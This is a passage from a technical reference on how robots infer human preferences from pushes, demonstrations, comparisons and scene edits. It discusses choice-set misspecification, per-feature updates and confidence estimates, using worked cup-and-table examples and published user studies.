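Fifteen people then taught a seven-jointed arm one of three tasks, five people to a task. Each person used the combined method and three alternatives, giving six pieces of feedback per method. The first alternative copies people's actions, the second infers a reward from demonstrations and learns to maximise it, and the third starts from demonstrations and then asks for rankings. The combined method had lower regret than the second and third alternatives on every task, and lower regret than all three alternatives when the task was to keep the arm away from the person's body. Participants also rated it as the best learner.

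No participant in the study taught a version restricted to one kind of feedback, so the evidence that mixing feedback helps comes from the simulations. Participants did not rate the combined method as significantly easier to teach, and they were no more positive about showing different types of feedback. They preferred the combined method to the two methods in which the robot had to practise using a reward, but those took more than 15 minutes to train, compared with about 10 for the combined method. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that the wait may have affected the ratings.

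Two more simulations compared the neural network with methods based on features. Those methods did as well as the network or better when the robot had every relevant feature. With 500 simulated people who each gave one demonstration and answered ten comparisons, Bıyık and colleagues' method beat the network when the method had all three features. When it lacked one, it got worse as the answers came in, because it attributed them to the two features it had, and the network ended with lower regret.

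Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, found less benefit from combining kinds of feedback. They simulated six kinds, including corrections, in ten environments such as walking robots and highway driving, and trained a separate reward model on each kind. Averaging the six models matched the best single kind in one environment and did no better than the average single kind in another. They used 10,000 examples of each kind, while Mehta and Losey's experiments used six pieces of feedback. Combining kinds may help most when there is little feedback of any kind, but the two studies also used different tasks and methods, so comparing them cannot settle this. Averaging finished models also differs from multiplying likelihoods, since the average counts a poor model as much as a good one unless the designer adds weights. Metz and colleagues tried weighting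 the models by their confidence, but this also failed in some cases.

Mixing kinds of feedback could also let a robot learn that one kind is biased, if the two disagree in a consistent direction. Neither group tested this. Mehta and Losey describe a person who cannot reach across a table, so all their demonstrations stop short of the goal. The same person could still watch two complete motions and pick the better one.

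### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Unlike the other kinds of feedback so far, the scene edits that Ngui and colleagues propose change the robot's surroundings. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until that motion becomes acceptable. In the choice model, the options are scenes, and the grounding of each is the fixed motion carried out in that scene. Path length, speed and posture are the same for every option and cancel out, so only the positions of the objects can explain the choice.

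Ngui and colleagues teach the robot a new feature instead of using the choice formula to estimate weights. They use "traces", sequences that run from a bad arrangement to a good one, and train a network on pairs of moments so that the feature's value falls along the sequence. A trace can consist of arm positions or object positions. The most consistent of their three networks takes each object's position relative to the robot's hand as input, so moving the laptop left changes the input in the same way as moving the hand right.

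When the only task was to avoid a laptop, arm traces were enough for every network tested to learn the feature. The network given relative positions also learned it correctly from scene edits alone. With the same edits, the other two networks, which work out the relations between objects themselves, marked too wide an area as forbidden. An earlier method that records only the positions of the robot and the objects could not learn the feature's values from edits, although it marked small areas directly over the laptop.

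Another task was to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers gave the robot ordinary arm traces with an open cup. With a closed cup, they gave it "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. The two networks that had overreached did best on this task, with almost no error for the closed cup. The earlier method could not represent whether a cup was open, so it learned the same rule for both.

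The researchers plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. That choice would be a meta-choice in Jeon and colleagues' sense. If a person reaches for the laptop when the arm is just as close, the robot can learn something from that choice before the person moves either one, provided that the choice was deliberate and moving the laptop wasn't easier.

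## When the robot assumes the wrong alternatives

A person can only reject a push they were able to make. Suppose the robot arm is so stiff that the person at the table can press the cup down to H but not to K. They can still leave the arm alone (R) or lift it (U). The robot doesn't know how stiff the arm feels to them, and assumes they rejected K as well.

The earlier inference from a push to H shows what this costs. As before, the weights are (1, 0.5) under A and (0.2, 1) under B, the two are equally likely, and β is 5. (The cup figures in this section are this reference's own working.)

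| Options the robot assumes | Probability of H under A | Probability of H under B | Belief in A after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, H and U (correct) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| R, H, K and U | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

On this arm, H is the best a type A person can do, so the push is good evidence for A. The robot that includes K predicts that a type A person would have pushed further, so it treats the push as weaker evidence for A. Including K hardly changes its prediction for a type B person, who would rarely have chosen K anyway.

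The error would be hard to notice because the robot plans H with either belief. It switches to K, the path a type A person likes best, only once its belief in A passes 0.77. If the person repeated the same push on several runs before the robot replanned, its belief would pass 0.77 after two pushes with the correct set of alternatives and after seven with the wrong set.

### Five kinds of mismatch

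*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the options the robot assumes differ from those the person had. In its opening example, a shopper chooses an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that thinks the shopper compared it with the cheaper packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

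If the person does something outside the robot's set, the robot can detect that the set is wrong and fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues set that case aside and sort the rest by whether the person had access to the best option in either set, and by whether the robot's set leaves out options the person had, includes options the person lacked, or does both. One of the six combinations cannot occur, because if the robot's set lies entirely inside the person's, the person has access to every option in either set. The cup examples below are for a type A person, whose best option is K.

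| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's set | Cup example: real options, then assumed options | Mean regret (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | R, H, K, U, then R, H, K | 0.04 (0.49) |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | R, H, K, then R, H, K, U | −0.04 (0.49) |
| A3 | Yes | Some missing, some extra | R, K, U, then R, H, K | −0.001 (0.60) |
| B2 | No | Too large | R, H, U, then R, H, K, U | 0.23 (0.64) |
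| B3 | No | Some missing, some extra | R, H, U, then R, H, K | 2.06 (6.38) |

The regret figures come from simulations in four grids of 20 by 20 squares. An agent started in one corner and had up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner, and some squares contained lava. The reward had a weight for lava, a weight for the goal and a penalty for every step. The robot was given the goal weight and had to infer the other two.

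For each grid and class, the researchers drew six random pairs of sets from all the paths that were best under at least one reward. The simulated person always chose the best path in their own set. The researchers then ran the inference twice, once with the person's real set and once with the robot's assumed set, and had the robot plan with the average reward under each belief. Regret is the reward lost by using the wrong set instead of the right one. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes makes the robot more confident of the truth than the evidence warrants.

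The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set usually made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad runs, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for about half of the mean over 24 runs. The simulations show that this kind of mismatch can lead to very high regret, but there were too few runs to estimate how often.

A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would choose the same option from their actual set as from the set the robot assumes, and that every such pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped. Swapping the roles turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. The cup example shows how a gain can arise. A type B person leaves the stiff arm alone because R is their best option. A robot with the correct set raises its belief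 in B to 0.76, while a robot that wrongly counts K as rejected too raises it to 0.87, which is closer to the truth.

The theorem has little bearing on an actual robot, because the robot's designer is likely to get the set of alternatives wrong in the same direction every time. For example, a designer who forgets that some people have weak arms will overestimate, in every task, what those people could have done.

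### A person who only considers reaching the goal

In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues also tested a mismatch that was not drawn at random. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because most people think of a goal as the place where a task finishes. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and its set included a path that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal.

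The person had to demonstrate a long path that crossed some lava. The robot took this as a rejection of the path without lava, an option the person had never thought of, and formed badly wrong beliefs about the reward. This single extra option led to a regret of 0.67.

The smooth grounding for pushes rules out this mistake because every bent path keeps the original goal. But a robot that treats a push as a full demonstration could make it.

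### How a robot learns the opposite of the truth

The gradient derived earlier shows when an update goes backwards. For any finite set, the step is β(Φ(chosen) − E[Φ]). Multiplying it by the person's true weights θ gives

β × (true reward of the chosen option − average true reward the robot expected).

If the person chose the best option in the robot's set, this number is positive, and the step points at least partly towards the true weights. This happens whenever a person who makes no errors could have chosen that option, which includes A1, A2 and A3. If the person chose the worst option in the robot's set, the number is negative whatever the robot currently believes, and the step points away from the true weights.

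The best option in a poor set can easily be the worst in the set the robot assumes. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a person who dislikes lava and long journeys has two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set omits the other bad path and includes several paths that are shorter and cross less lava. The chosen path is the longest in that set and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

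When the robot's set also includes the other bad path, the robot can tell that the person avoided something worse. In that version of the example, it correctly learned that the person dislikes lava but still got their attitude to long journeys wrong. A robot whose set contains all of the person's real options will therefore never see the person pick the worst one, as long as at least two of those options differ in value.

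Suppose a type A person is sitting too far away to touch the arm. R is then the only possible outcome, so the lack of a correction is no evidence of what they prefer. A robot that assumes they could have produced R, H or K treats R as their choice, even though it is the worst of the three for type A. Its belief in A falls from 0.50 to 0.11, and it concludes that they are content with a high cup.

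### Whether to assume a larger or a smaller set

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of alternatives. This makes B3 less likely and A2, where they found regret to be negative on average, more likely. Avoiding B3 is the stronger reason, because the average gain in A2 was only 0.04, with a standard deviation twelve times as large.

The same results also support giving the robot a small set. If the robot's set lies inside the person's, the only possible class is A1, which had a mean regret of 0.04. If it contains the person's set, the possible classes are A2 and B2, and B2 had a mean regret of 0.23. However, a person with more options may do something outside the robot's set. This is less serious for pushes, because the robot sees the corrected trajectory before it learns and can add it to the set.

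Jonnavittula and Losey (2020, *I Know What You Meant*) argue that a robot should assume a small set of alternatives. They consider someone steering a robot arm with a joystick who wants to carry coffee upright but cannot avoid spilling most of it. A robot that compares this attempt with every possible motion finds many that spill less and concludes that the person wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when people make no errors, a robot that overestimates the person's options can become certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates them at worst learns nothing, which happens when its set contains only the motion it saw, because every reward then explains that motion equally well.

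On the stiff arm, the small set does better. The 0.70 that the pairwise reading gives for A is close to the correct 0.73.

The guarantee that a small set does no harm depends on the person making no errors and the robot assuming they make none. Suppose the arm moves freely, and a person with weights (1, 1) stops at H because K would be worse for them. The robot uses β = 5 and starts with equal probabilities for (1, 1) and A. After one push, it gives the true weights a probability of 0.59 if K is in the set. Without K, the probability is 0.47, because a type A person gains more from moving R to H, and the robot can't take into account that this person chose not to go on to K. After ten identical pushes, the probability is 0.98 with K and 0.25 without it.

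The two groups also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a set makes the robot overconfident, and their simulations show the same effect. Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such sets and found that they tended to leave the robot underconfident. Both can happen when β is finite. For example, adding K made the cup robot less sure after a push to H and more sure after a type B person left the arm alone.

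Jonnavittula and Losey had ten students control a seven-jointed arm with a joystick. The robot compared each demonstration with a small set of motions that the same person could probably have produced: noisier versions, versions with fewer joystick commands, and versions with steadier commands. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly, for example by linking the arm's sideways motion to the tilt of the cup. The robot with the small set came closer to the intended reward than one that assumed people could show any motion, and participants preferred it (p < 0.01). The small set helped people who faced a real limitation, but the study could not measure its disadvantages for people who faced none.

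Neither group tested pushes. Freedman and colleagues chose demonstrations because they are simple to ground, and Jonnavittula and Losey's participants used a joystick. A push has fewer possible outcomes than a demonstration, which should make wrong assumptions about the alternatives less harmful, but the robot also has to guess how far the person could have moved the arm. It can't find out just by waiting to see whether K ever appears, because a missing option may be one the person can't produce or one they don't want. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that when β is 5, a person with one good option and one bad one has at most a 29 per cent chance of showing the bad one at least once in 50 attempts.

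The cup robot needs K only if the person could have produced it, so the designer would benefit most from knowing how hard this person can push this arm. The robot could measure that in a short trial before the task. Without a measurement, a designer choosing between a large and a small set has to guess whether the person stopped at H because of their limits or their preferences. Listing more options to be safe also adds more near-copies, which cause the distortions described earlier.

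### When a push changes more than the person meant

The robot can also be wrong about which effects of a push the person wanted. Someone who presses a seven-jointed arm down to lower the cup may tilt the cup too. With the linear update rule, they then have to push again to undo what the robot learned from the tilt.

Losey and colleagues' linear rule changes every weight at once. They call this version all-at-once and also propose a one-at-a-time version, which changes one weight per push. In the one-at-a-time version, the robot assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, though they may turn to a different feature at the next.

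To guess which feature the person meant, the robot asks what a perfect correction of each would look like. Let ΔΦ be the feature difference Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), and let J_i be the direction in which the feature counts of the best trajectory would move if weight i changed slightly. (These are the same derivatives that the Kalman filter uses.) Someone who wanted to change only weight i, and did it perfectly, would produce a difference along J_i. Losey and colleagues allow for imperfect people with

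P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|),

and the robot picks the feature i with the highest value.

Computing J_i takes too long while someone is pushing, so they assume that changing weight i mainly changes feature i. J_i then becomes a list of zeros with a one in position i, and the rule reduces to updating the weight of whichever feature changed the most:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(0, …, ΔΦ_i, …, 0).

For the cup, the push from R to H changes closeness by 0.4 and directness by −0.2, so the robot raises the weight on closeness and leaves the weight on directness unchanged. In the local-set reading, K had much the same effect on the directness weight. Here that effect doesn't depend on whether the person could have reached K, so it also holds for the stiff arm. Updating only closeness also makes the step size easier to choose, since any value from 1.25 to 3.3 makes H the new plan, compared with 1.0 to 2.0 for the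 linear rule.

The drawback is that someone who doesn't care about a direct path can't show this with a push that mainly lowers the cup. The rule also depends on the scale of the features. If the designer measured directness in units a third as large, the same push would change it by −0.6, and the robot would infer that the person dislikes direct paths and learn nothing about the table. Losey and colleagues normalise all the features to the same sensitivity to avoid this.

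### Testing one feature at a time

In a simulation, a point robot carrying coffee had to learn to stay closer to a table. It also had a feature for its distance from the person, which the person did not care about. When the simulated person corrected perfectly, the all-at-once and one-at-a-time versions of the robot behaved identically. The researchers then added noise and a bias, so that the person tended to pull the robot towards their own body while correcting its height. Over 100 runs, the person corrected the all-at-once robot at an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.56. The all-at-once robot had wrongly learned that distance from the person mattered, and the person used the extra corrections to undo this.

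Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, then used both versions on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The robot scored trajectories by path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weights on both height and angle were wrong.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
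| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Error in cup angle at the end | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Error in height at the end | One-at-a-time worse (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |

The one-at-a-time robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks, and participants said they had to undo less. But it did worse on height when height was the only thing to fix. One likely reason is that pushes that tilted the cup more than they lowered it taught the robot only about the angle.

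The simulation had predicted fewer corrections, but participants did not push for less time or with less force. The motions the arm carried out were about equally good. The robot ended up with better weights in the harder task, which would matter on later runs, but the study didn't include any.

### When no known reward explains the push

Both versions assume that the person's reason is on the robot's list of features. If it isn't, the robot learns from whichever listed feature the push happened to change, as in the earlier case of the lamp that the arm kept blocking. A robot that keeps a full probability distribution over the weights has the same problem, because it only compares its hypotheses with one another, without checking whether any of them is good.

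*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the rationality coefficient β to detect this. If a push looks like a poor choice under every reward the robot can represent, the robot should conclude that it doesn't understand the push. The robot therefore estimates a new β for each push, instead of one for each type of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues do. The extended version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), calls this β the robot's situational confidence. It also fixes the length of θ at one, which gives β a definite scale.

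When the robot learns from demonstrations, it has time to compute a joint belief over β and θ. If all the probability falls on β = 0, its beliefs about θ do not change. This calculation is too slow to run during a push, so Bobu and colleagues assume that the person first decides which feature counts they want and then looks for the easiest push that produces them.

This assumption gives the robot a new and much smaller choice set, made up of all the pushes that would have led to the same feature counts as the one it felt. They all earn the same reward, so θ cancels out, and only the effort differs. Let u_H be the person's push, u* the smallest push with the same result, and k the number of joints. After a Laplace approximation of the normaliser, the log-likelihood of β is

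−βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β,

plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

A person who wants the cup lower and pushes straight down wastes no effort, so β̂ is very high. A person who pushes sideways and lowers the cup only slightly could have lowered it that much with far less force, so β̂ is low. Suppose there are seven joints, λ is 1, and a push of squared size 1 would have been enough. A push of squared size 1.1 then gives a β̂ of 35, and a push of squared size 5 gives 0.9.

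To turn β̂ into an update, the robot needs to know which values are normal. The researchers recorded pushes for which they knew the person's reason, and fitted one distribution of β̂ to pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to pushes that they couldn't. From these the robot computes w, its probability that a new push is one it can explain, and applies

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αw(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

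If w is one, this is the linear update rule. If w is zero, the robot learns nothing.

Under this formula, if a feature responds in proportion to the push, pushing twice as hard in the same slightly wrong direction quadruples the wasted effort and cuts β̂ to a quarter, so a firm push looks less meaningful than a gentle one. The smallest push u* can also be a combination of joint torques that no single hand could apply, so even a careful person may look inefficient. Fitting the distributions to recorded human pushes partly corrects for this, but only for people who push like those recorded.

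### Testing the confidence estimate

Twelve people supplied the recorded pushes, each correcting a cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. The researchers then varied which of these features the robot knew about. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). When the robot did not know that feature, β̂ was close to zero. The push still changed the features that the robot did know, so the linear rule would have learned something false.

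Twelve people then corrected the arm's height or the cup's angle, with and without the relevant feature on the robot's list. The robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than the one that used the linear rule when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the two did equally well when it was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046), though they did not think it understood the task better.

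The method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing. An arm that ignores a push it cannot explain is back to plain impedance control. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every hypothesis. The study also covered only features for which the researchers had already collected labelled pushes, and a robot in a new home would have no such data.

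Demonstrations from another twelve people show that the robot's confidence can be too high or too low. The robot's features were efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep a cup away from their own body, a feature the robot lacked, its confidence was generally low, as intended. But from one starting position, some of their motions happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were avoiding it. In another task, the robot had the right feature, the cup's height added up over the whole motion. The best motion by that measure drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. The robot identified the right weights only after pooling all twelve demonstrations.

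The estimate β̂ does not reveal a wrong choice set like the one in the stiff-arm example. A person who presses straight down as hard as they can, but gets only as far as H, has pushed efficiently, so the robot becomes confident. If it also counts K as rejected, it still underestimates how much they care about the table. Conversely, suppose someone wants the cup lower but can reach the arm only from the side. The robot could have understood this correction, but the awkward push gives a low β̂, so the robot ignores it.
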